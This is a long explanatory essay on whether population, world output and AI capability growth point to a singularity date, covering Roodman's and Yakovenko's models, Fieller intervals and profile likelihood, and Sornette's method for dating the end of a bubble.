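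In Kremer's feedback loop between population and technology, the broken link is the one from technology to people. Technology has continued to advance, but people who are richer, healthier and better able to control their fertility have smaller families. The growth rate no longer rises with the population, and since the 1960s it has fallen while the population more than doubled. (Output could in principle keep accelerating without faster population growth, so its record needs a separate look.)

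The formula had no variable that could have indicated the fall in global birth rates. Its only inputs are the date and three constants fitted to data from before the fall. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing smaller families. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to von Foerster, because the paper recommended halving the birth rate, and that is roughly what happened, though through families' choices rather than central control. Population is still growing mainly because past growth left so many people of childbearing age, and because people live longer.

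Other people also saw the possibility in 1960. MacEachern found a letter to von Foerster from a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *Time*. She identified the variable that mattered, writing that if women could have only the children they wanted, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". She described women who had no access to safe birth control and went through pregnancies they had not chosen. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

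### A peak in place of the singularity

Yakovenko revisited the problem in 2025 with data up to 2023. In this analysis, population followed a hyperbola with ε = 1 from about 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030, three years after the date predicted in 1960. In Yakovenko's view, the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels caused the switch to this faster curve. After 2000, the points on the plot of 1/N turn away from the straight line and do not reach zero.

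To describe the turn, Yakovenko borrows a formula from quantum physics:

N(t) = C / √[(t* − t)² + τ²]

Here C is a constant and τ is a cutoff time. When t* is much further away than τ, the τ² term hardly matters and the curve is nearly an ordinary hyperbola. Close to t*, the τ² term keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the singularity becomes a peak of height C/τ. The best fit has τ = 32 years and a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The curve is symmetric about its peak, so the population would fall to 5.82 billion in 2062, the same level the curve gives for 1998, 2τ or 64 years earlier.

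Yakovenko connects these 64 years with the length of a human life. On a hyperbola with ε = 1, the growth time 1/g equals the time left until t*, so it was 300 years when t* was 300 years away and would be 30 years when t* was 30 years away. Yakovenko expects this pattern to break down once the growth time is comparable with a lifespan, much as the regular pattern of eddies in a turbulent fluid breaks down at the small scale where viscosity dominates. The cutoff in the formula keeps 1/g from falling below 2τ.

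The idea has some appeal because the growth time on the plain hyperbola reaches 64 years in 1966, about when the actual growth rate peaked. But a lifespan is not a hard limit. Several countries' populations have grown by more than 3% a year for decades, which is a growth time of 33 years or less. The full formula also gets the turning point wrong. It puts the fastest growth in 1998, at about 1.6% a year, but the actual peak was above 2% and came three decades earlier. The hyperbola had stopped fitting long before 2000. With Yakovenko's parameters and no cutoff, it gives more than 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion. The gap is easy to miss on a plot of 1/N because large populations all lie close to zero.

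The predicted peak already looks doubtful. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's and put the population at 8.062 billion in 2023. If it has since grown by about 75 million a year, it passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025 and is still rising. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s, as Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* reported in July 2026. Yakovenko notes that the UN has been moving its expected peak earlier, and argues that a delay of a decade or two beyond 2030 would be trivial on the scale of human history. But the UN's date is more than five decades later, and the forecasts differ even more after the peak. For the population to fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, annual deaths would have to exceed births by an average of about 1% of the population from 2030.

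The year 2030 is also less of an independent prediction than it seems. Yakovenko's formula is symmetrical about t*, so its peak must fall on the singularity date, whatever the value of τ. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had modified the same hyperbola so that the yearly increase in population peaks at t* and the population itself levels off. Yakovenko rejects that version because the increase peaked decades before 2030. But the two formulas are almost identical long before t*, so data from the centuries of hyperbolic growth cannot show whether the population will decline, as in Yakovenko's formula, or level off, as in Kapitza's. Yakovenko could estimate the length of the cutoff, 32 years, only from recent data, because the population had already departed from the hyperbola. Von Foerster had no such data in 1960.

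## Does the history of world output point to a singularity?

World output has accelerated over the past 12,000 years, and a growth law fitted to the whole record predicts infinite output around 2047. However, the same law implies growth of about 7% a year today, roughly twice the actual rate.

### A shared date for people, output and share prices

Johansen and Sornette looked for a singularity in world population, gross world product (GWP) and share prices, including a Dow Jones series that reaches back to 1790, and reported that all of them are consistent with the same date, 2052 ± 10. They interpreted the date as a regime change, a switch from one pattern of growth to another, smoothed out by friction and the finite size of the world. They took the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that the transition had begun. That peak came about 80 years before the predicted date, a gap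 as long as a human lifetime but only 4% of their 2,000-year record.

GWP contributed little to this agreement. Johansen and Sornette fitted it with the singularity date fixed at 2040, 2050 and 2060, and found all three fits satisfactory. When they let the date vary, only population and two American share indices gave reliable results. In their fits to an index of world share prices, dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 went with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. The date is hard to estimate because a higher exponent makes up for a later date, so the curve hardly changes over the years with data.

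For population, they fitted a curve with oscillations that speed up towards the singularity, and repeated the fit with recent data left out.

| Population data up to | Singularity date |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 |
| 1980 | 2043 |
| 1990 | 2043 |
| 1998 | 2056 |
| Late 1999 | 2062 |

The fit to 1970 was set aside as discrepant. The other fits, including three that drop early data instead of recent data, put the singularity between 2043 and 2062, which gives the ±10 years. Because these fits share most of their data, their spread is not a proper margin of error. Adding a single data point, the UN's estimate that the population would reach 6 billion in October 1999, moved the date by six years. Overall, the date moved 28 years later as 30 years of data were added, as one would expect if no singularity lay ahead.

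### Output as a random path

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treats the history of GWP as one of many paths it could have taken. The version that Roodman posted in May 2026 still uses data that end in 2019. The main series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends at $73.6 trillion (in 1990 dollars). In the notation used so far, the model is

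growth rate = a·Y^ε + δ + random shock

Here Y is gross world product (GWP), a·Y^ε is the usual feedback from the level of output to its growth, and δ is a constant rate of gain or loss, such as the decay of tools and knowledge. Shocks arrive continuously and have lasting effects. For example, an epidemic that shrinks output also slows later growth, while an early invention of the wheel speeds up later growth. In one of Roodman's simulated histories, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE.

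Without shocks and with δ = 0, Y^(−ε) falls to zero in a straight line, but shocks make it fluctuate as it falls. Roodman chose the form of the shocks so that formulas economists already used to study interest rates would apply. These formulas give the probability of each GWP figure given the one before, whether the gap is 5,000 years or nine. Roodman then used maximum likelihood, choosing the constants that make the observed sequence most probable.

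The result is ε = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Korotayev and Malkov found a similar value from the relationship between output and population. Between the years 1 and 1973, output grew roughly as the square of population, so if population follows a hyperbola with ε = 1, output has ε = 0.5.

### Why explosion is nearly certain in the model

In Roodman's fitted model, the chance that output never becomes infinite, starting from its 2019 level, is about 1 in 10^69. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

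With the fitted constants, the typical shock in 2019 is large, at about 10 percentage points of growth a year, whereas actual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. Even so, a run of bad shocks only postpones the explosion unless output falls so low that decay outweighs the feedback. That threshold is about $69 million a year, a millionth of the present level.

The chance of never exploding therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Roodman also fitted a series that begins a million years ago at $50 million a year, below that fit's threshold of $77 million, and from there the chance is 98%. The 1 in 10^69 probability for 2019 also assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, which is far less certain than such a small probability implies.

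Output becomes infinite by 2047, the median year, in half of the model's possible futures. Roodman's 95% range of ±16 years reflects uncertainty about the fitted constants, not about the choice of equation. Without random shocks, the wait until the singularity is 1/(ε·g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. With ε = 0.55 and the model's growth rate of 7%, the wait from 2019 is 26 years, which puts the singularity in 2045. The shocks add about two years.

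### How far the date moves

Roodman's median date depends on where the series starts and on how many recent figures it includes.

| Start of series | Figures after 1950 | ε | Median date | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| 1 million BCE | One per decade | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| 10,000 BCE | One per decade | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |

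Roodman mildly prefers the last row because its series starts after the development of language, which probably changed how innovation spreads, and because one figure per decade leaves out most short booms and slumps, which can bias ε downwards. These reasons are sensible, but if the model were correct, adding annual figures should not matter much, and adding them moves the date by 26 years. The preferred fit also contains only eight figures from 1950 onwards, the period that agrees least with accelerating growth.

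Roodman's fits to related series put the singularity at 2175 for population and 2028 for income per person. In Roodman's own theory, all parts of a connected economy blow up at the same moment, so these dates cannot all be right. Roodman warns that the model suits GWP better than the other two series. The fit for income per person is poor, since its median path from 10,000 BCE blows up by 6600 BCE.

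The singularity date fitted to GWP also moved later as data were added. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median date was 2031, so 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later. An alternative GWP series by the economist Brad De Long, also ending in 2000, gave a median date of 2022. That year has passed, as have 1987 and 2006, the dates from Korotayev and Malkov's fits to GWP up to 1973.

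### Predicting later periods from earlier ones

Roodman also tested how well the model predicts each observation from earlier data alone. When the model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of its predictions. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though Roodman had refitted the model each time to include the earlier surprises. The four figures since 1990 all fell at low percentiles.

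The table compares actual growth, calculated from Roodman's data, with the growth that the preferred fit gives for the output levels at the start and end of each period, leaving out the shocks.

| Period | Fitted law (% a year) | Actual (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20–0.32 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.32–0.40 | 0.19 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40–0.56 | 0.52 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56–0.71 | 0.84 |
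| 1870–1913 | 0.7–1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2–1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1970 | 1.7–2.8 | 4.8 |
| 1970–1990 | 2.8–4.1 | 3.4 |
| 1990–2010 | 4.1–6.0 | 3.4 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0–7.1 | 3.5 |

Growth was slower than the law predicts until 1700, faster from 1820 to 1970, and slower again after 1990. If the deviations were random shocks, a high one would be equally likely to be followed by a high or a low one. Roodman's test finds that runs like these would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The law captures the rise in growth over twelve millennia, but it has been wrong in the same direction for centuries at a time. The singularity date it predicts also depends on the growth rate of the next few decades.

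### Steady growth in the richest countries

Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. World output has also settled down. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) found from World Bank data that its growth was 2.7% in 2014 and approaching a constant 2.5%. (Roodman's figures are higher because they give more weight to poorer, faster-growing countries.)

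Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology or population grows at a constant rate. If every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. Population is the most natural candidate for a steadily growing input, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. The steady growth of the past two centuries might therefore be a temporary pause in a longer acceleration.

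Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, at first found this persuasive but changed his mind, as he explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. Steady growth does have a reasonable explanation: ideas get harder to find, but the number of researchers has grown roughly exponentially. The acceleration in Roodman's model depends largely on higher output leading to more people. Davidson argues that this link ended around 1880, when fertility began to fall even as incomes rose.

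Roodman's own example economy supports Davidson on this point. Its output can explode unless β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is above about 10, and Roodman's estimate of β for the United States since 1930 is only 4. But if population is held fixed in the same equations, the threshold falls to about 2.6, so an economy with β = 4 no longer explodes.

Davidson also objects that the model infers today's growth rate from the level of output and ignores the observed rate. The model therefore gives 7% growth for 2020 and a median date of 2043 for growth to reach 30% a year, the top of the 20–30% range that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used to define transformative AI. When Davidson made the model start from 3.5%, the recent world average, the date moved to about 2075. Starting from 2%, the recent rate in the richest economies, moved it to 2110 or later.

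The delay is so long because the first doublings of the growth rate are the slowest. With ε = 0.55 and no shocks, going from 2% to 4% takes about 45 years, but going from 7% to 14% takes only 13. Davidson accepts that these adjustments may overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow. They still seem the better guide to the next few decades, because the unadjusted model's starting growth rate doesn't match the world's actual rate.

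Davidson concludes that Roodman's model is useful for showing that growth could accelerate dramatically, but is otherwise not very informative. Advanced AI could restore the broken link between output and ideas if more output led to more AI systems, and these produced more ideas. But the model assumes that the link already works, so it cannot predict when AI might restore it.

### How much rests on ancient guesses

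If the last century does not fit the law, the evidence for it has to come from earlier figures. A reader replying to Davidson called those for 5000 BCE "really shaky". Estimates of ancient population usually agree to within 30%, but this is partly because scholars copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Income estimates are even more doubtful, because for most dates before 1500 Roodman had to assume that income per person rose and fell with population. The series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think it rose in Europe after the Black Death.

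Roodman gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones and tested how errors in them would affect the projection. Dividing the earliest figures by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, moved the median singularity date only from 2047 to 2050. Multiplying them instead moved it to 2043. The date therefore changes little if the estimates of ancient output are consistently too high or too low. The test does not cover errors that change the shape of the curve, such as a missed boom or collapse.

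The same reader suggested that modern statistics understate recent growth because they handle new products such as the iPhone badly. Davidson replied that statistics for the 1700s and 1800s have the same problem, and that attempted corrections are far too small to make recent growth fit the model.

### One accelerating law or several eras

As Roodman explains, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different model in 2000, describing two million years of GWP as a sum of exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate. Johansen and Sornette identify these exponentials as hunting, farming and industry, and report that each grew over a hundred times faster than the one before. A sum of three exponentials is finite at every date, so this model has no singularity. However, Hanson expected another era, with a doubling time measured in days. If such eras kept arriving, each much shorter than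 the last, their lengths could add up to a finite total, and the model would then have a singularity.

Both descriptions fit the long record. Hanson also plotted GWP against the time left until 2050, with both axes logarithmic, and found a fairly straight line with waves at the transitions between eras. A believer in a single law can treat those waves as noise, but Hanson considers them the most important feature of the record.

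Growth rates since 1820 favour separate eras. The growth rate rose well above the fitted law during industrialisation and has been nearly constant since 1970, as expected within an exponential era. Roodman's statistical test rejects exponential growth at a single rate for all 12,000 years, but that is a much weaker rival than Hanson's model. However, Hanson's three exponentials need six constants, so a good fit is less impressive, and two past transitions are very little evidence for the timing of a third. If Hanson is right, steady growth today is almost no guide to when the next era will begin, and the change could be sudden.

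### Roodman's conclusion

Roodman does not expect infinite output and reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it is in standard growth theory. Two simulations illustrate this. In the first, Roodman ran the same model economy twice, with starting stocks of technology, capital and skills that differed by 0.3%. One run decayed into poverty and the other exploded around 1800. In the second, Roodman added natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. Output took off as before, quickly exhausted the resources and fell to zero.

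On this view, the next large change could be a boom, most plausibly through AI, or a collapse. This conclusion is easier to defend than the predicted date of 2047, because it requires only that growth depends strongly on the level of output, not that one law holds until then. The long record supports this dependence, but the past half-century does not, because output has risen more than fivefold since 1970 without a lasting rise in its growth rate.

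## How precisely can a singularity date be estimated?

A singularity date is usually far less certain than the growth figures behind it. Data can clearly show that growth is speeding up and still leave the date uncertain by decades, or set no upper limit on it. Better data would reduce most of this uncertainty, but some will remain if growth depends partly on future chance events.

### The date as a ratio

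On the plot of 1/g, the inverse of the growth rate, hyperbolic growth gives a straight line that falls by ε a year and reaches zero at t*. Let t̄ be the middle of the period with data and m the height of the fitted line at that point. The line then reaches zero at

t* = t̄ + m/ε

The date therefore depends on a ratio of two estimates, and a ratio is unstable when its denominator could be zero. If the errors in the denominator are normally distributed, the ratio has no mean or variance, as Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios*. In one extreme case, the mean of many such ratios is no more informative than any single one, so averaging several doubtful singularity dates may not produce a better one.

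The standard solution goes back to the statistician E. C. Fieller in 1940. Take any candidate date, u years after t̄. The height of the fitted line there is m − ε·u. If the errors of the individual points are independent, the standard error of this height is √(s_m² + u²·s_ε²), where s_m and s_ε are the standard errors of m and ε. The candidate belongs to the 95% interval if the height is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. (For short series the multiplier is somewhat larger.) Squaring and collecting terms gives

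(ε² − 1.96²·s_ε²)·u² − 2·m·ε·u + (m² − 1.96²·s_m²) ≤ 0

If ε is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, the first coefficient is positive, and the dates that satisfy the inequality lie between two finite limits. If ε is closer to zero than that, the coefficient is negative, and every sufficiently distant date satisfies the inequality. Far from the data, the height of the line and its standard error both grow in proportion to u, so their ratio approaches ε/s_ε. If that ratio is below 1.96, the test does not rule out distant dates.

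The table applies this to a quantity that grows at 5% a year in the middle of the record, so m is 20 years. It uses s_m = 0.6 years and an estimated ε of 1. In every row, the best estimate of the singularity date is 20 years after the middle of the record. The last column shows the more common approximation, which treats the ratio as a linear function of the two estimates.

| Standard error of ε | ε in standard errors | Fieller's 95% interval (years after t̄) | Common approximation |
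|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 14 to 33 | 12 to 28 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 11 to 93 | 4 to 36 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 10 to 1,000 | 0 to 40 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 9 to no upper end | −4 to 44 |

Spreading the same number of equally accurate points over about 10, 5, 4 and 3.5 years would give these standard errors, so a modestly shorter record can turn a useful interval into one with no upper limit. The approximation hides this because it gives a finite, symmetrical range even in the last row, where the data are compatible with exponential growth and thus with no singularity.

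*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) shows the same result geometrically. The two estimates form a point surrounded by an uncertainty ellipse, and each straight line from the origin through the ellipse represents a possible ratio. If the ellipse reaches the axis where the denominator is zero, the possible ratios extend to infinity. Franz stresses that no method can avoid this. Any procedure that always returns a finite interval, including the ordinary bootstrap (which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data), can miss the true value far more often than the stated 5%.

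Fieller's formula also works on the plot of 1/x if ε is 1. On that plot a zero slope would mean no growth, so the interval for a growing quantity is nearly always finite. But it is finite only because the analyst has assumed the strength of the feedback instead of estimating it.

### Small changes in ε

The time from today to the singularity is 1/(ε·g). Li and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a growth rate of 0.154 a month (a doubling every 4.5 months) and ε = 0.39, a value from a model of automated AI research. These values give 17 months. With the same growth rate, the time is 11 months for ε = 0.6, 32 months for ε = 0.2 and 65 months for ε = 0.1.

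An error of 0.1 in ε shifts the estimated date much more when ε is small. Lowering ε from 0.6 to 0.5 delays the singularity by two months, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 delays it by 32. A symmetric margin of error in ε therefore produces an asymmetric one in the date. If ε is 0.39 ± 0.2, the singularity could come almost 6 months earlier than the central estimate or more than 17 months later.

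The formula must use the current growth rate. If 4.5 months were instead the time the next doubling will actually take, the wait would be 19 months, not 17.

Growth rates estimated from a short stretch of a single record can also be badly wrong. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated chains of events in which each event triggers, on average, slightly more than one other, as in the early phase of an epidemic. The true long-run growth rate was 0.10 per unit of time, but estimates at three moments in the same run were 0.41, 0.21 and 0.32. Using 0.41 for g in 1/(ε·g) would make the estimated wait about a quarter of its true length. When the true rate was 0.40, the estimates were much closer, at 0.37, 0.38 and 0.40.

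### A later date with a larger power

With P for the power 1/ε, the hyperbolic curve is x = C/(t* − t)^P, and its growth rate is

g = P/(t* − t)

Doubling both the power P and the time left therefore leaves the present growth rate g unchanged but halves the rate at which g is rising, which is g²/P. On a plot of log x, the height of the curve fixes C, and its slope fixes only the ratio of P to the time left. Estimating P and the time left separately requires the curvature, which is much harder to measure than height or slope.

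Yakovenko notes that plotting log x against log(t* − t), as von Foerster and his coauthors did, is good for finding the power but problematic for finding t*, because the analyst has to choose t* before drawing the plot. In *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) call a parameter "sloppy" if it can change a lot, together with others, while the fit hardly gets worse. They found that the singularity date is among the sloppiest parameters in the curves used to date the end of share-price bubbles. They attribute this largely to fitting a function that goes to infinity, and say the oscillations in those curves have little to do with it.

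An invented example shows the size of the effect. The true curve is again x = 20/(20 − t), so the power is 1 and the singularity comes in year 20. Someone measures x every two years, with errors of about 2%, and records these values:

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.62 | 2.04 | 2.53 | 3.30 |

A profile likelihood shows how well the model can do for each possible date. The analyst fixes t*, chooses the best values of all the other parameters, notes how closely the curve fits, and repeats this for the next date. Here the calculation is simple. For a fixed t*, log x is a straight-line function of log(t* − t), so ordinary linear regression gives C and P. If S is the sum of the squared errors in log x and the typical error is 0.02, the relative likelihood of a date is

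exp[−(S − S_min)/(2 × 0.02²)]

A date has a relative likelihood of 0.5 if the data are half as probable under the best curve with that date as under the best curve overall. The 95% interval contains the dates with a relative likelihood above about 0.15.

| Assumed t* | Best power, data to year 10 | Relative likelihood, data to year 10 | Relative likelihood, data to year 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0 |
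| 16 | 0.71 | 0.87 | < 0.001 |
| 18 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 22 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 24 | 1.29 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 1.71 | 0.20 | < 0.001 |
| 40 | 2.40 | 0.08 | < 0.001 |
| None (exponential) | – | 0.003 | < 0.001 |

In year 10, the analyst can be confident that growth is faster than exponential, but the singularity date is still very uncertain. The best estimate is year 17.5, with a 95% interval from 13.5 to about 33. The power rises with the assumed date, and all the curves in the table give growth of between 6% and 7% in year 5, the middle of the record.

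Including the last two points shifts the estimate by three years, to year 20.5, and narrows the interval to between 18.6 and 23.5. The shift is this large even though the quantity follows a perfect hyperbola and the measurements are good. The two points help so much because x grows by more than 60% between years 10 and 14, where curves with different singularity dates separate. The estimate is particularly sensitive to the last point, and would have been about nine months later if the measurement in year 14 had been 2% lower.

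If an analyst assumes that ε is exactly 1, the same eight points give a far narrower interval, 19.7 to 20.4. The assumption is true in this example, but with real data, most of that apparent precision would come from the assumption.

A profile can also have more than one peak. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, fitted the Shanghai stock index up to its high on 12 June 2015 and found two dates for the end of the bubble, 18 June and early July, that fit the data almost equally well. They also warn that an ordinary profile likelihood is often too narrow, because for each date it treats the best-fitting values of the other parameters as known. Their modified version corrects for this.

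### Fitting choices and misleading standard errors

The scale used to measure errors affects the estimated date. In a fit to log x, a 2% error counts equally wherever it occurs. In a fit to x itself, a 2% error in year 14 of the example counts over ten times as much as one in year 0, because x is more than three times as large and the method squares the errors. In a fit to 1/x, the oldest figures have the most influence. Logs are appropriate if the real errors are roughly constant in percentage terms, as they are for many historical estimates.

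Some analysts add a constant to the curve, x = A + C/(t* − t)^P, because part of the quantity may not take part in the acceleration. This makes the date much harder to determine. The curve

x = 0.40 + 395/(25.6 − t)²

stays within 1.5% of the true curve in the example from year 0 to year 14, but becomes infinite more than five years later. Without the constant, the data had ruled out any date after 23.5.

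Correlated errors are probably the most common reason for error margins that are too small. Standard formulas assume that the errors in different data points are independent, but a census that misses a region will often miss it again ten years later, and historians adjust one another's estimates. If each error carries over 80% of the previous one, a long series determines its trend only as precisely as one-ninth as many independent points would, so the true standard error is three times the reported one.

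In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitted growth models to estimate how many people each case infects. They fitted some models to weekly cases and others to the running total, in which every past error carries over into all later figures. The estimates were fairly accurate on average either way, but with running totals, the 99% intervals contained the true value only about a quarter of the time.

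The review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* reports the same pattern in published models, with the typical interval about 85% narrower in fits to running totals than in fits to separate counts. A wrong assumption about the size of random errors has a similar effect. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* compares two error assumptions for the same outbreaks. The central estimates are identical, but for influenza and COVID-19 one assumption gives intervals too narrow to see on the graph.

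Brée and colleagues tested estimates of the singularity date on 1,000 artificial price series that resembled the Hong Kong stock market before the 1987 crash. All the series had the same known singularity date, and their errors kept 94% of their size from one day to the next. From about 60 trading days before the singularity, the average of the 1,000 estimates was close to the true date. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of the individual estimates was about half the time left. A 95% interval calculated 60 trading days before the singularity would therefore run from the day of the calculation to 120 trading days later, even though the model was exactly right.

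### Progress in random steps

In the examples so far, the growth curve was exact and only the measurements were uncertain. Li and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which an observer knows the current state and every parameter, but progress comes in steps at random times. Each improvement raises capability A by a fixed percentage, and the average wait for the next one is proportional to 1/A^ε. As in the smooth model, a singularity is impossible if ε is zero or below and certain if ε is above zero, but its date now has a probability distribution.

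Suppose that each improvement doubles capability, and that the first takes 4.5 months on average. With ε = 0.39, each later one takes on average 0.76 times as long as the one before, so the expected total is

4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

The actual waits vary around these averages, and the total has a 90% chance of falling between 10 and 32 months. The table gives results for other step sizes with the same initial pace of progress.

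| Size of each improvement | Mean wait (months) | 5–95% range (months) | Chance of a singularity within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

The singularity date is easier to predict when progress consists of many small improvements, because long and short waits between them largely cancel out. With only a few large improvements, the date depends heavily on how soon the next one comes. Li and colleagues present these figures to illustrate their theorems, not to forecast AI progress, and the size of an "improvement" has no obvious counterpart in real data.

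As the singularity approaches, the forecast range narrows in absolute terms but not relative to the time left. After each improvement, the process starts again with all its expected waits shortened by the same factor, so the distribution of the time left shrinks but keeps its shape. For doubling-sized steps, the 5–95% range always runs from about half to 1.7 times the expected time left. That is 10 to 32 months when the expected time left is 19 months, and 2 to 7 months when it is 4 months.

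This makes the current doubling time more useful for planning than a calendar date. Li and colleagues calculate that, to have a 95% probability of being ready in time, a response that takes 12 months to prepare must be started while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their illustration, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so it would already be too late for that response.

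### An infinite expected wait

In practice nobody knows ε exactly, and this uncertainty changes the distribution much more than random steps do. The wait in the smooth model exceeds t if ε is below 1/(g·t). If values of ε just above zero are about equally plausible, the probability of a wait longer than t halves each time t doubles. Waits of 10 to 20 years then add as much to the average as waits of 5 to 10 years, as do waits of 20 to 40 years, and so on without end. The expected wait is therefore infinite, even if we assume that ε is positive and the singularity will come.

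As an example, Li and colleagues use a published estimate of λ/β, the ratio that must be above 1 for automated AI research to produce a blowup. The estimate's 90% range is 0.73 to 2.09. If the ratio is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The median is still meaningful here, but an average date would depend entirely on where the analyst cut off the longest waits.

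### How early acceleration shows

Telling whether growth is accelerating at all is easier than dating the singularity. The ideal observer imagined by Li and colleagues knows the initial pace and the possible acceleration in advance, and accepts a 5% risk of error. For small steps, the number of improvements this observer needs is approximately

n ≈ 3.19/[ε·log(1 + h)]^(2/3)

where h is the size of each improvement, such as 0.1 for 10%. The quantity in square brackets measures how much each improvement speeds up the next. If it is eight times smaller, the observer needs only four times as many improvements, because the speed-up accumulates and later waits differ more and more from those of steady growth. The table gives exact results for ε = 0.39.

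| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until then (months) | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If each improvement is small, the observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the expected wait still lies ahead. If each improvement doubles capability, nine improvements multiply it by 512, and less than two months remain on average. Real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that an observer who did not know the initial pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough.

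### Checks for a published date

Anyone who publishes a singularity date should be able to supply the following:

- An interval for the date with the exponent left free, and with no upper end if the data do not provide one. It also matters whether the authors would have published an open-ended result. If researchers report a ratio only when its interval is finite, Franz notes, the reported intervals can contain the true value arbitrarily seldom.

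- The dates that the same method gives when the last one, two or several points are left out. *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* discusses a refit by the economist James Feigenbaum, who dropped the final year of data before the crash of October 1987. The predicted crash moved to June 1986. The paper replies that its own method would have rejected that fit, which is a fair defence only if the rules for rejecting fits are fixed in advance.

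- The effect of plausible revisions to the latest figures, which are often the least settled. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes such a case. METR estimates the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes half the time. When it corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the figures for recent AI models fell by up to 20%, and those for earlier ones by less.

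- Fits of other curves, including some without a singularity. A close fit is weak evidence, as Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026), in *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, show. They fitted a singularity formula to an S-shaped curve that levels off, and it explained 99.6% of the variation. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares steady, accelerating and levelling-off trends in METR's estimates, and finds that the forecast depends heavily on a choice of shape that the data do little to settle.

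- A test on artificial data. The analyst can generate many series from the fitted curve, with errors as large and as correlated as the real ones seem to be, and count how often the stated interval contains the known date. King and colleagues also recommend checking whether the artificial series look like the real one. In their Ebola model the overall trend matched, but the artificial case counts jumped around more from week to week than the real ones in Guinea and Liberia, a sign that the model was missing something about how the disease spread.

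## How does Sornette's method date the end of a bubble?

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues date the end of a bubble by fitting a curve to the price that becomes infinitely steep at the singularity date t*, which the bubble literature calls the critical time t_c. They treat t_c as the most probable time for the bubble to end, either in a crash or by levelling off.

In *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2011) define a bubble as a temporary period of faster-than-exponential price growth. Economists usually mean a price well above an asset's fundamental value, but nobody knows that value precisely, and a price that grows exponentially may simply be following a fundamental value that does the same. Under Filimonov and Sornette's definition, an asset can be in a bubble without being overpriced.

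### From imitation to the risk of a crash

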